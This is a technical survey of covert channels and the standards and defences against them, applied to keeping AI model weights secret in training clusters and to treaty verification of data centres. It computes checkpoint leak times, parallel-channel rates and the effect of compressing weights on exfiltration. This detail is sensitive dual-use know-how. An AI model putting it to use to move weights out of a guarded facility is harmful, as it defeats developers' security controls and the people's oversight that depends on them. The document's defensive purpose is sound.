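A channel with lower bandwidth can also be the more dangerous one. Gligor estimates that channels based on processor scheduling could reach 5 to 300 bits per second on fast workstations of the early 1990s. The upgraded directory channel carried less than 1 bit per second on the machine in his guide, which makes it acceptable under the guideline. Yet he thinks attackers are much more likely to use the directory channel, because it is noiseless and they can control it. Background programs interfere with scheduling channels, and the attacker has little control over the scheduler.

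The risk of detection, which bandwidth alone does not measure, also complicates the order. A noiseless channel is easier to audit correctly than a noisy one, so an attacker who fears detection may prefer a noisier channel.

The guideline also applies its thresholds to each channel separately. Suppose an attacker can run a pair of cooperating programs on each of 1,000 machines in a cluster, and each pair has a channel of 0.9 bits per second, which the guideline accepts. Together the channels carry 900 bits per second, or about 3.5 gigabytes per year, and the low programs can freely combine what they receive because they all have the same label. On a large cluster, limiting each channel therefore does little to restrict leakage unless the total is also limited. This problem was smaller on the systems the Orange Book was written for, which were single computers with a limited number of shared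 resources.

### The case for tolerating slow channels

The Department of Defense defended its tolerance of slow channels on the grounds that, for many kinds of channel, reducing the bandwidth below a certain rate also slows the system down for legitimate users. It added that every multilevel system has some slow channels that are "deeply ingrained in the system design" and could be very expensive to remove.

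Each round of the full-disk channel takes 20 milliseconds. If the developer slowed the channel only by adding a delay to every round, each round would have to last one second to limit the channel to 1 bit per second, and ten seconds to limit it to 0.1. Ordinary programs that request disk blocks would have to wait too. Delaying only the refused requests, which are rare in normal use, would slow these programs less but, as calculated earlier, would also slow an attacker less.

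This is a good reason to tolerate some leakage, but it does not justify using the same threshold for every channel. The overhead of slowing a channel depends on how the channel works, as the Department of Defense acknowledged. Gligor describes one channel, based on the numbers a system assigns to new processes, that developers can reduce from as much as 500 bits per second to almost nothing with negligible overhead. If a channel of 0.9 bits per second could be removed with equally little overhead, there would be no reason to leave it in place, but a developer who accepted any rate below 1 bit per second might keep it anyway.

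The trade-off also depends on what the owner stands to lose. A company could reasonably accept a 10% slowdown on the machine that stores its encryption keys and refuse the same slowdown on its training cluster. Gligor therefore wants the limits to be based on an analysis of the threats where the system will operate, which the product's developer usually cannot do in advance.

### Covert channels in the Common Criteria

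The Orange Book's successor is the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard. ISO/IEC publishes its second part as *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). The Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book's fixed classes with catalogues of requirements. A buyer or vendor selects from these to write a specification, and a laboratory evaluates the product against it.

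The standard at first kept the duty to search for covert channels. Version 2, in use around 2000, had a separate group of requirements for covert channel analysis. At the three highest of its seven assurance levels, developers had to identify channels and estimate their capacity. Version 3.1 dropped the separate group in 2006 and left covert channels to the general vulnerability analysis. An evaluator may still look for them there, but a high assurance level no longer implies that the developer has listed channels and their rates.

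The standard's second part, a catalogue of security functions, also addresses the control of covert channels. In version 3.1, it includes optional requirements on "illicit information flows". A specification can use these to limit the capacity of such flows, eliminate some or all of them, or monitor those that exceed a given capacity. The specification's writer chooses the maximum, so the requirements set no fixed figure like the Orange Book's 100 bits per second. An evaluation tests for these requirements only if the specification includes them.

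The standard is still changing, so buyers should take the exact wording from the newest text. Common Criteria (2025) lists corrections and interpretations for all five parts of the 2022 edition, and ISO/IEC has marked its version of Part 2 for revision.

### SC-31 in the NIST catalogue

US federal agencies choose their security controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The control for covert channels is SC-31. CSF Tools' *SC-31*, a page on an independent website that reproduces the catalogue, gives the version that followed Revision 4. In that version, the organisation must analyse the system's communications to identify potential covert channels, choosing whether to cover storage channels, timing channels or both, and must estimate the maximum bandwidth of those channels.

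SC-31 resembles the B2 and B3 requirements, but in its basic form it does not require anyone to slow, close or audit a channel. Three optional enhancements go further:

1. Test some of the identified channels to find out which ones an attacker could exploit.
2. Reduce the maximum bandwidth of the identified channels to values that the organisation chooses.
3. Measure the bandwidth of selected channels in the system's operational environment.

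The second enhancement is the closest equivalent to the Orange Book's thresholds, but it lets each organisation set the numbers. This answers Gligor's main objection, since an organisation can choose one limit for a system that holds images and a much lower one for a system that holds keys. But an organisation could also set a limit of a million bits per second and still comply. A team with no analysis of its own may copy the figures from 1985, which would bring back the problems of a single threshold.

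The third enhancement adds measurement at the site where the system runs, which the Orange Book's product evaluations could not provide because evaluators did not consider the site. Noise from other jobs will usually lower the measured rate below a laboratory estimate, but an attacker who waits for a quiet period may exceed the measured rate.

NIST also publishes baselines, which are sets of controls that organisations adopt as a starting point. CSF Tools lists seven, including low, moderate and high baselines for both general systems and industrial equipment, and none of the seven includes SC-31. An organisation that meets the high baseline therefore need not look for covert channels unless it or its customer adds the control.

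Leaving SC-31 out of the baselines makes sense for the many systems that have only discretionary permissions, where searching for covert channels would be pointless. The control's guidance describes covert channel analysis as meaningful where information might cross between security domains without authorisation, such as in a system that holds export-controlled information and connects to external networks. It also recommends the analysis for multilevel systems.

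An AI developer that keeps labelled weights on a cluster with outside connections fits this description closely, whether or not export controls apply to the weights. If the developer reports only that it meets the high baseline, its customers and regulators learn nothing about covert channels. They would have to ask whether it has added SC-31, which enhancements it has adopted, and what bandwidth it has chosen for each kind of secret. According to the guidance, a system's developers are in the best position to identify its potential channels, so a company that rents its cluster would also need answers from the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer.

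## Closing, slowing and auditing channels

If a covert channel has more bandwidth than an organisation is willing to accept, the organisation can remove the channel, slow it down, or leave it open and record its use so that attackers risk detection.

### Dividing resources by label

Giving each label its own pool of disk blocks closes the full-disk channel, because a Secret process can no longer use up the blocks that Unclassified processes need. Separate pools waste space, however, since an Unclassified program may run out of blocks while the Secret pool is half empty.

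IBM's security manual *AIX Version 7.2* describes such pools for Trusted AIX, the edition of IBM's UNIX that enforces mandatory labels. To reduce the waste, the system can move unused resources from one pool to another over time. This creates a new but slow channel, because the amount it moves depends on what Secret programs are using. If the system moved space once an hour and chose among 16 possible amounts, the channel would carry at most four bits per hour, or about 0.001 bits per second.

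A system can divide some resources by label without significantly slowing down. Gligor gives the example of the names that UNIX programs use to find shared message queues and memory. In an example from the AIX manual, a print service lets users see all their queued jobs, whatever the label, so a high process can put secret data in the names of print jobs for a low process to read. The remedy is to show only jobs whose labels the user's current label dominates.

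A memory bus can't be split into separate parts, but a system can divide its use by time. Gligor describes a mode for multiprocessor machines in which processes run simultaneously only if they have the same label, so a high sender and a low receiver never compete for the bus. If every waiting process has a different label, all but one processor sit idle. The loss is much smaller when large groups of processes share a label. Gligor would let administrators switch the mode on and off.

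### Four ways to allocate a shared resource

Proctor and Neumann attribute many covert channels to the way systems allocate resources among levels. They compare four strategies, using processor time as the main example:

- Static allocation gives each level fixed time slots. The processor stands idle during a level's slot if that level has no work, so there is no channel but a lot of waste.
- Dynamic allocation gives time to whichever level needs it. This is the most efficient strategy, but a low process can detect how busy the high ones are.
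- Delayed allocation lets a high level borrow time that lower levels are not using. The lower level can always reclaim it, and waits equally long whether the time was free or on loan.
- Manual allocation lets operators change the shares using information from outside the system, such as which projects are due to run. They must not use the current load, because a Trojan horse could be creating it.

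Delayed allocation closes the channel by making every request wait as long as the slowest reclaim. If a low process got free time at once but had to wait for borrowed time, it could tell from the delay whether a high process had been using that time. Proctor and Neumann concede that in bad cases delayed allocation is less efficient than static allocation.

### The case for separate hardware

Proctor and Neumann use this comparison to argue that security levels should not share processors. To close every channel, a shared processor would need a safe way to allocate its time, memory, bus and all its kernel's internal tables. They doubt that a practical general-purpose kernel can avoid dynamic allocation in its lowest layers. Static allocation might work throughout, but the shared processor would then be hardly more efficient than separate processors, and buyers would have less reason to trust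 it.

Their alternative is a distributed system in which each processor handles one level and only simpler devices, mainly disks and network connections, serve several. They sketch a disk drive that serves one level at a time on a fixed schedule. It returns its arm to a set position at the end of each period, so one period's requests cannot affect the next. High processors could read low data from this disk, while most programs would use ordinary single-level disks. Nobody had tried to build such a drive when they wrote.

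The design has drawbacks besides the extra hardware. People must do part of the work of downgrading data (moving it to a lower label), and the system cannot automatically confirm that data written to a higher label has arrived. A separate processor for each label would also be impractical with hundreds of labels. In that case, Proctor and Neumann suggest grouping labels so that anyone cleared for one label in a group is cleared for all of them. Covert channels within a group would then reveal only data that its users are already cleared to see.

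They reject slowing as a general solution because it delays a leak but doesn't prevent it. In their example, a channel sends one bit every thousand seconds, and a quarter of the bits arrive wrong. If the sender keeps repeating the answer to a yes-or-no question, an attacker can still be 99% sure of the answer after about five hours.

This objection is convincing for short secrets that stay valuable. It is weaker for large files, because a checkpoint that would take 30 years to leak is in practice protected. Proctor and Neumann allow a similar exception for tactical military data that loses its sensitivity before a slow channel can release it. Their other argument, that nobody can find and safely allocate every shared resource in a complex processor, applies to secrets of any size. Researchers keep finding channels in GPUs, which supports this argument.

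### Adding delay and noise

Developers usually add delays only to the rare error messages that a system returns when a resource runs out. Gligor recommends delays that administrators can adjust, because a faster machine needs longer delays to keep a channel at the same rate.

A delay placed deep inside the TCB covers every operation that reaches the resource, but it must be long enough to limit the fastest one, so it slows the others unnecessarily. A delay nearer the surface can be set separately for each operation. However, one UNIX call returns the same error whether the table of open files or the space for file records is full, so the error at that level does not identify which channel the caller is using.

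An attacker can also defeat a delay by running many sender-receiver pairs, so the AIX manual recommends applying the delay across all processes that might be using the service. A single queue that answers one request per second would limit all the pairs combined to about that rate.

Delays are unsuitable for channels that use routine operations, such as the one based on process numbers. Choosing unused process numbers at random removes most of that channel's signal if there are enough numbers to choose from.

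Another way to add noise is to run extra programs that keep changing the shared resource. Gligor reports reductions of at most about 75%, which would still leave about 12.5 bits per second on a channel of 50 bits per second, and the extra programs slow the system for other users. The AIX manual advises against these programs because they have no easy way to detect when noise is needed.

### Fuzzy time

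Wei-Ming Hu introduced "fuzzy time" in 1991 for the VAX security kernel, which ran virtual machines with different labels on one computer. Fuzzy time disrupts timing channels by making the receiver's clock imprecise. Programs see only a virtual time, and the kernel randomly varies how that time relates to real time.

If the system adds a random error of up to 10 milliseconds in either direction to each clock reading, the gap between two readings can be wrong by up to 20 milliseconds. In the earlier processor-time channel, a gap of 20 milliseconds meant 0 and a gap of 80 milliseconds meant 1. The receiver would measure a gap of 0 to 40 milliseconds for a 0 and 60 to 100 milliseconds for a 1, so this slow channel would still work without errors.

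A fast channel loses much more bandwidth. If the sender signals a 1 by making each memory access one microsecond slower, the receiver has to time more than 40,000 accesses before the total extra time reliably exceeds the error. This would limit the sender to fewer than 25 bits per second, however fast the hardware.

Gligor reports that fuzzy time slowed a VAX system by 5–6%. He considers it practical even where performance is a significant concern, but he gives no channel rates from before and after its use. The benefit depends on blurring every clock a program can use, and according to the AIX manual, a process can estimate time by counting its own instructions. Fuzzy time also doesn't stop the disk-arm channel described earlier, which needs no clock.

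Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, consider it infeasible to deny attackers access to real time except in extremely constrained settings. They mention StopWatch, a cloud system that comes closer by running three copies of each program and releasing each visible event at the median of the three times. This works but greatly reduces performance.

### The NRL Pump

Mandatory labels allow a low process to send data to a high one, but reliable communication also needs acknowledgements from the high process. Without them, the low process cannot detect whether its data arrived or whether it is sending too fast. The high process can use these acknowledgements to signal to the low one by varying when it acknowledges each message.

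A buffer between the low process and the high process solves only part of the problem. It stores each message from the low process and acknowledges it at once, so the acknowledgements normally carry no information about the high process. But the high process can stop collecting messages until the buffer fills up. The buffer then has to delay its acknowledgements, and the low process can detect the delay.

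The Pump, which Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), adds random delays to this buffer. It works as follows:

1. The low process sends a message, and the Pump stores it.
2. The Pump calculates how long the high process has taken, on average, to accept recent messages.
3. It draws a random delay with about that average, waits, and then acknowledges the message to the low process.
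4. Separately, it delivers stored messages to the high process and records how quickly that process accepts them.

The low process therefore sends at about the speed the high process can handle, and the buffer rarely fills. Suppose the Pump averages over 100 messages and the high process normally takes 10 milliseconds for each. If the high process takes 20 milliseconds once, the average rises by only 0.1 milliseconds, which the random delays hide. To double the average, it has to take 20 milliseconds for each of 100 messages in a row, or two seconds in total. With direct acknowledgements, the high process could send a bit with each message.

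The Pump still leaks a little, because its average has to follow the high process's real speed for communication to be efficient. A later version, the Quantized Pump, makes the remaining leak easier to control by changing the low process's speed only in fixed steps. If the speed could go up one step, down one step or stay the same every 100 seconds, each choice would convey at most log2 3, or about 1.6, bits, and the leak could not exceed about 0.016 bits per second. The owner can lower this limit by lengthening the interval, but the connection then adapts more slowly.

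The Pump controls only this one connection. If the two processes also share a cache, they can ignore the Pump and use the cache.

### Time protection in seL4

Ge and colleagues added a set of mechanisms called time protection to the seL4 microkernel to counter channels through caches and other hidden processor state. Its main principle is that a system must either partition a shared resource between security domains (groups of programs that the policy keeps apart) or reset it before another domain uses it.

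A system can partition a large cache by page colouring. The address of a page of memory determines which part, or "colour", of the cache can hold it. A cache of size S, with w places in each set and pages of size P, has S / (w × P) colours. The second-level (L2) cache on one tested Intel processor held 256 kilobytes with eight places per set. With 4-kilobyte pages, it has 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours, so the system can give two domains four colours each. The first-level (L1) data cache holds 32 kilobytes and has only one colour, so page colouring cannot partition it.

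The system therefore has to flush, or empty, the L1 caches whenever it switches between domains, along with other small stores on the core, such as the branch predictor. It also takes four less obvious steps:

- It gives each domain its own copy of the kernel, because domains can signal through the kernel's traces in the cache. In a test with only the users' memory coloured, this channel carried 395 bits per second.
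- It loads the little kernel data that domains still share into the cache before each switch ends, so that later access times do not depend on the previous domain.
- It makes every switch last equally long. Flushing takes longer when a program has changed more of the cache, so the duration would otherwise carry a signal.
- It blocks interrupts that belong to other domains, because a sender could set a timer to interrupt the receiver's turn.

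For each channel, Ge and colleagues measured the average information the receiver gets from each symbol, in millibits (thousandths of a bit). Random variation produces a small reading even when no channel exists, so they also calculated how large a reading chance alone could produce.

| Channel on the Intel processor | Unprotected | With time protection | Explainable by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
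| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Table of recent address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Duration of the flush | 8.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Time protection closed most of the channels or made them negligible, but the L2 cache channel still leaked 50.5 millibits per symbol. Ge and colleagues attribute this leak to the prefetcher, hardware that guesses which data a program will need next, because switching it off reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits. At the kernel test's rate of one symbol every two milliseconds, 50.5 millibits per symbol would amount to about 25 bits per second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in about ten seconds.

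Some of the successful results are also less conclusive than they appear. On an Arm processor, the duration of the flush originally revealed 1.4 bits per symbol. After the change, one version of the test measured 0.21 bits, and chance alone could produce a reading of up to 0.237. The test therefore found no evidence of a channel, but it could have missed a considerable one.

The overhead was small. Switching domains on the Intel machine took about 30 microseconds, or 0.3% of a 10-millisecond turn, while emptying all the caches took 271 microseconds. Each of the four benchmark programs shared a core with a competing program, with half the cache each. The one that slowed most ran 5.5% slower, and another ran 2% faster because the competing program could no longer push its data out of the cache.

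Current processors lack some of the features that time protection needs. The Intel machine had no usable instruction for emptying only its L1 caches, so the kernel filled them with its own data and relied on undocumented behaviour to remove everything else. The memory bus is a bigger problem. Intel's control over each core's memory bandwidth is only approximate, so Ge and colleagues excluded the bus from the covert-channel tests by letting only one domain run at a time.

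Better hardware support can require only a small change to the processor. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) adds one instruction to OpenC910, a commercial processor design with published source code. The instruction clears the small stores of state throughout the core. Some of this state records where the processor keeps a program's current values, so the kernel first saves those values to memory and reloads them afterwards.

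The method, combined with the processor's existing instructions for emptying caches, closed the three tested channels, which used the two L1 caches and the branch history. Programs ran 1.0% slower on average, and none slowed by as much as 1.6%. Wistoff and colleagues claim that the method covers all state on the core, but they tested it on one core with a coloured L2 cache, so their results don't apply to competition between cores.

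Tests like these cannot prove that no channel remains. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argues that a proof is possible if the hardware meets a suitable contract with the operating system. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes time protection and the hardware mechanisms in a form that researchers can connect to seL4's existing proofs about storage channels.

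### What an audit log can show

An ordinary audit log records which process made a request, which object it named, the labels of both, and whether the request succeeded. To detect a covert channel, an auditor also needs to know which shared variable the request changed or revealed. Gligor notes that the log formats of his day had no field for this.

In the full-disk channel, a refused request for a block probably means that the process has just learned the disk is full. A successful request may come from a sender taking the last block, a receiver reading a 0, or a program saving a file. Because the same operation both changes and reveals the number of free blocks, an auditor cannot tell from the log which process is sending and which is receiving.

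An attacker can make the record still harder to interpret by spreading the signal over several channels, so that each one seems to carry only a constant stream of 0s or 1s. Auditors also cannot find out what leaked, since the sender can encrypt the data first. In *Auditing the use of covert storage channels in secure systems*, Shieh and Gligor (1990) argue that systems that meet only the Orange Book's minimum requirements would miss many uses of storage channels. They conclude that detecting every use would require major changes to the audit system.

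Several operating systems offered covert channel auditing. A Multics help file, *display_system_audit_flags* (1984), describes a setting that logs every operation a program could use as a channel, for senders above a chosen label and for all receivers. The UNIX documentation page *Auditable events* lists one event for channels above a threshold and another for every occurrence of such channels. Both are available only in a high-security release.

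The AIX manual advises developers to audit channels between 0.1 and 100 bits per second whenever possible, but notes that auditing is useful only if the event is rare in normal work. A program's discovery that higher-labelled print jobs exist is probably rare enough. A sender can also signal by changing the size of a shared database, which affects how long the receiver's next entry takes. Logging every database access would not help much there, because the few malicious accesses would be hard to pick out from the legitimate ones.

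The size of the secret also affects how easily an audit can detect a leak. Suppose a cluster normally refuses 1,000 requests for disk space per day. Leaking a 256-bit key by filling the disk adds about 128 refusals, which may look like ordinary variation in demand. Leaking a one-terabyte checkpoint adds about four trillion, which an auditor could hardly miss if the log records them. Competition for a cache or a memory bus usually does not appear in the log, because programs read and write memory without calling the TCB each time.

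### Shared accelerators and storage in a training cluster

Giving each label its own GPUs is the strongest of these measures and may waste little capacity. An AI developer probably needs only a few labels, and most of its computing may belong to one of them. If a cluster has 10,000 GPUs and reserves 300 for Unclassified work that uses them 40% of the time, an average of 180 reserved GPUs sit idle, or 1.8% of the cluster. The waste would be much greater if two labels each needed most of the cluster at different times.

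Administrators could reduce the leak through manual allocation, which means moving whole servers between labels on a published schedule and clearing their GPU memory and local disks before each move. Delayed allocation suits a training cluster poorly because Unclassified jobs would take priority over the Secret training run. Also, if removing a training job from a server took ten minutes, an Unclassified job would have to wait ten minutes even for a free server.

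Dividing a single GPU between labels gives weaker protection, because the counters that NVIDIA's partitions share can still leak a key in a fraction of a second. Time protection for GPUs would need a documented way to reset or divide all such shared state, and Ge, Wistoff and their colleagues tested time protection only on conventional processors. Hiding the GPU's shared clock would hinder a channel like Han and Talbot's, but the attacker might use a counting program to keep time instead.

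The cluster's network needs similar treatment because programs at one label can detect heavy traffic at another. Proctor and Neumann point out that encryption does not help, since it hides the messages' contents but not how much capacity they use. A small group of Unclassified servers could have its own switches. Reserving a fixed share of a common network would be less attractive if the training run needed the full capacity.

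Giving each label its own storage quota and job queue would close the channels that depend on exhausting a shared resource. A low process could still time its requests to a disk server that Secret jobs also use, so the checkpoints should have their own servers. Training data and code could still enter through a gateway like the Pump, whose random delays would probably slow bulk transfers very little if each message were large.

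Auditing is most useful for the scheduler and the file system, which already handle requests one at a time and can log refusals. It does little against channels inside a GPU.

Even complete separation, with separate processors and disks, does not prevent information from being hidden in data that the developer deliberately releases from the Secret side, such as test scores, usage figures and the model's answers to customers. The developer therefore also needs a person or a trusted program to check each release, or a cap on how much data can leave.

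## How long a model checkpoint takes to leak

Separate hardware for every label is expensive, and the cheaper defences leave some slow channels open. Whether a developer can live with those channels depends on the leak time:

leak time = size of the secret in bits / rate of the channel in bits per second.

A one-terabyte checkpoint contains 8 × 10^12 bits, so leaking it at 5 kb/s takes 1.6 × 10^9 seconds, or about 51 years. The table compares the leak times at this rate and four others with two years, a rough guess at how long a stolen model would stay worth having.

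| Rate | Leak time for one terabyte | Compared with two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | About 253,000 years | 127,000 times as long |
| 100 bits per second | About 2,500 years | 1,270 times as long |
| 5 kb/s | 51 years | 25 times as long |
| 1 Mb/s | 93 days | About an eighth |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | About 1/8,000 |

These times assume that the channel runs continuously and that every bit arrives correctly. A rate of 5 kb/s is 50 times the Orange Book's threshold for a high rate, yet judged by leak time, it is slow enough to keep a whole checkpoint safe by a wide margin. At about 127 kb/s, the leak would take two years. At 1 gigabit per second, it could finish before anyone responded to an alarm.

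### How large models are and how soon they age

Developers replace their models quickly. In the blog post *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison reports that the Chinese company Moonshot introduced a new licence with its Kimi K2 model in July 2025 and released the weights of Kimi K3 a year later. His *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* (2026) covers a new version of a model whose previous weights came out four months earlier.

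Two years therefore seems a generous estimate of how long a checkpoint would interest a thief who wants to compete with the leading developers. It may be too short for a thief who wants the model for a crime it can already help with, who would lose interest only when an equally capable model is free to download. That might happen much sooner or much later than two years.

The size of a checkpoint is also uncertain. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes, while the DeepSeek model has 1.7 trillion and takes up 0.89 terabytes. In *text compression can be used to help secure model weights* (2026), Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues assume about one terabyte for a leading model whose weights are secret. A commenter on their post thinks 1 to 10 terabytes is more reasonable, partly because Anthropic has written of securing "multi-terabyte model weights".

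Some valuable sets of weights are far smaller. A company can adapt a public model by training a small add-on, called a LoRA, and keeping only that part secret. Rinberg and colleagues put a typical LoRA at 10 to 200 megabytes. At 5 kb/s, that would leak in about four and a half hours to four days, so the size of the weights does not protect such a company.

### The case for tolerating a few kilobits per second

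In May 2026, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, published a survey that argues for tolerating some leakage. The survey, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, considers future treaties that restrict what countries may do with AI chips. One party owns a data centre and promises, for example, not to run undeclared training. The other sends inspectors and installs network taps, which intercept traffic on the cables. The taps are useful only if nearly all communication passes through them, so the inspecting party must also stop the owner from moving data by hidden routes.

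MIRI proposes to allow covert channels of up to a few kilobits per second because they would be of little use to a cheater. They are far too slow for groups of servers to train a model together in the usual way, and almost too slow for them to run one together. At 5 kb/s, a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years to transfer.

The saving comes from the physics of weak signals. The Shannon-Hartley theorem gives the capacity C of a channel with random noise as

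C = B log2(1 + S/N),

where B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, this is close to 1.44 × B × S/N. Halving the signal then halves the capacity, but no amount of shielding brings it to zero. To hold a band of 1 gigahertz to 1 kb/s, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. A limit of 1 bit per second would require another factor of a thousand, through thicker shielding, stronger jamming or both.

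MIRI's example design surrounds each group of eight server racks with a sheet-metal enclosure and adds jammers, sensors and filters on the power cables. The parts would cost roughly $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. This estimate excludes guards and inspections. Destructively taking apart ten racks could cost tens of millions of dollars each time. The author spent three weeks on the research, found the price of the filters hard to estimate, and expects treaty members to build and attack a prototype before they trust the design. The figures support the claim that tolerating some leakage makes defences cheaper, but they are too rough to use for a budget.

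Karvonen made a similar argument for AI developers earlier, in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024). He proposed filtering outgoing data for output to which a language model would assign low probability. He argued that the filter need not check everything, since a thief limited to one gigabyte of unchecked data per day would need 2,000 days to remove the two terabytes he assumed for GPT-4, though he added that compression could reduce the time. One gigabyte per day is about 93 kb/s, some 20 times MIRI's allowance.

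### Physical channels out of a rack

The channels in earlier sections carry data from one program to another inside a computer system. MIRI's survey covers signals that leave the hardware through air, metal, water or cables. The table adds the time each type of signal would need to carry a one-terabyte checkpoint.

| Route | Rate in MIRI's survey | Leak time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips | 300 kb/s at very close range | 10 months |
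| The same, through 15 cm of concrete | 100 kb/s | 2.5 years |
| Ultrasound in air | 800 kb/s at 0.7 m, 180 kb/s at 6 m | 4 months, 17 months |
| Ultrasound through 63.5 mm of steel | 17.4 Mb/s | 5 days |
| Ultrasound across layers of steel and water | 4 Mb/s | 23 days |
| Power cables, with a hidden modem | Several Mb/s | Weeks |
| Power cables, using software alone | 1 kb/s | 250 years |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kb/s (estimate) | 10 months at 300 kb/s |
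| Magnetic fields through a metal cage | 40 bits per second at 1.5 m | 6,300 years |

The survey also lists hidden optical fibre, including fibre that picks up vibrations, with an expected rate of megabits per second with suitable equipment. MIRI proposes no specific defence against heat, radioactivity or gravitational waves because these channels are so slow. The list also includes people who carry drives in and out.

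Most of the fast routes require someone to plant a transmitter in the data centre. A thief who controls only software is limited to signals that ordinary components can produce. According to the survey, three of the measured examples in the table are of this kind: radio waves from memory chips, changes in a processor's power use, and magnetic fields that vary with the load on a processor's cores. If time were short, MIRI would deal with radio leakage and power cables first. Distance also limits the thief, because researchers measured most of these rates over a few centimetres or metres. The signal might get out of a rack, but a receiver would have to be close by and would then need its own way to get the data out of the building.

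MIRI claims that the possible physical routes are finite and that a defender can cover them all, and it invites readers to challenge its list. If the claim is right, an enclosure has an advantage over the searches described earlier, which cannot limit a channel that analysts have missed. Shielding and jamming weaken a radio signal whatever program or component produced it, but they do not affect a channel between a high process and a low process inside the same enclosure. If the low process has a permitted network connection, it can send what it receives over that connection, past the taps, unless somebody recognises the data.

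### What changes when the aim is to keep a secret

A treaty inspector has an easier task than a developer guarding its weights. In MIRI's setting, the suspected cheater owns the data centre, wants to stay in the treaty and loses if the inspectors catch it once. The inspectors can add detection layers over time and keep the sensitivity of their instruments secret. MIRI contrasts this with ordinary computer security, in which the defender may fail after a single mistake. Someone who steals weights and disappears does not care whether the developer discovers the theft a week later.

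The comparison with treaties is still fairly good for a whole checkpoint. Having 30% of the weights is of little use to a thief, so a developer who discovers the leak partway through can still prevent most of the harm. If the leak takes years, the developer has many chances to discover it.

MIRI's reasons for choosing a few kilobits per second also have more to do with hidden training and hidden use of a model than with theft. A developer can reuse the cost estimates and the physics, but it has to base its own limit on the size of its weights and how long they stay useful.

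### Many channels at once

A single channel of 100 bits per second takes about 2,500 years to leak a terabyte. If a thief has 1,000 such channels and each sends a different part of the checkpoint, the total rate is 100 kb/s and the leak takes two and a half years, slightly longer than the two-year guess. A cluster with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers, so 1,000 channels would be plausible for software that spreads through it.

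Dividing the leak among many channels is easy where servers answer customers' requests, because copies of the same weights are stored in many places. According to MIRI, a modern rack has enough fast memory for more than two copies of even the largest models. The channels must be independent, though, because a thousand pairs of programs that all signal through the free space on one disk would mostly interfere with each other.

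MIRI's proposal aims for a limit of around a kilobit per second on racks or groups of racks, so its parallel channels also have to be added up. If a data centre has 100 groups and each leaks 5 kb/s, a terabyte leaks at 500 kb/s in about six months, provided the signals also get past the building's own defences. The 51 years in the first table apply only if 5 kb/s is the limit for the entire facility.

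Power cables pose the same problem on a small scale. MIRI calculates that a commercial filter could still let through 10 kb/s or more per cable, so the 64 cables in a group of eight racks could leak at least 640 kb/s. MIRI's design therefore adds noise to bring each cable down to tens of bits per second. Inspectors can subtract this noise from their own measurements. At 30 bits per second each, the 64 cables would carry about 2 kb/s in total.

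If each parallel channel needs hidden hardware, adding channels makes the attacker more likely to be caught. When a fraction p of the racks contains a device and inspectors thoroughly examine n racks at random, they find at least one device with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Checking 20 racks therefore succeeds 88% of the time if 10% of the racks contain devices, and 18% of the time if 1% do. Inspections give the attacker a reason to use fewer channels, which slows the leak. This doesn't apply to software channels, because even a thousand copies of a program leave nothing to find inside a rack.

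### Sending a smaller file

Thieves can also shorten the leak by compressing the checkpoint. Developers already compress models to run them more cheaply, but a thief can compress further because the stolen file doesn't have to work efficiently, or at all, until it has been repaired with further training. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (Brown and Mazeika) claimed up to 16-fold compression on this basis. The later and fuller *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) claimed 16- to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs".

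Taken at face value, those ratios change the leak times for a one-terabyte checkpoint as follows.

| Total rate | Uncompressed | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 2,500 years | 160 years | 25 years |
| 5 kb/s | 51 years | 3.2 years | 6 months |
| 100 kb/s (1,000 channels of 100 bits per second) | 2.5 years | 58 days | 9 days |
| 500 kb/s (100 groups of racks at 5 kb/s) | 6 months | 12 days | 2 days |
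| 1 Mb/s | 93 days | 6 days | 22 hours |

A facility-wide limit of 5 kb/s barely keeps the leak time above two years if the checkpoint is compressed 16-fold, and falls far short at 100-fold. With a thousand parallel channels, the leak takes well under two years at either ratio. Whether the facility-wide limit is adequate therefore depends heavily on whether these compression ratios are achievable.

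Brown and colleagues compressed two Qwen2 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights, to three sizes each and repaired the compressed versions. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. They also measured loss, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next word, on ordinary web text. The original models scored 56.5% and 70.5% on MMLU, with losses of 3.28 and 2.55.

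| Model | Bits per weight | Times smaller than 16 bits | Exam score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% | 3.33 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% | 3.69 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% | 4.27 |
| 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% | 2.81 |
| 7 billion weights | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% | 3.16 |
| 7 billion weights | 1.52 | 11 | 48.5% | 3.22 |
| 70 billion weights | 0.1 | 160 | Not measured | Not measured |

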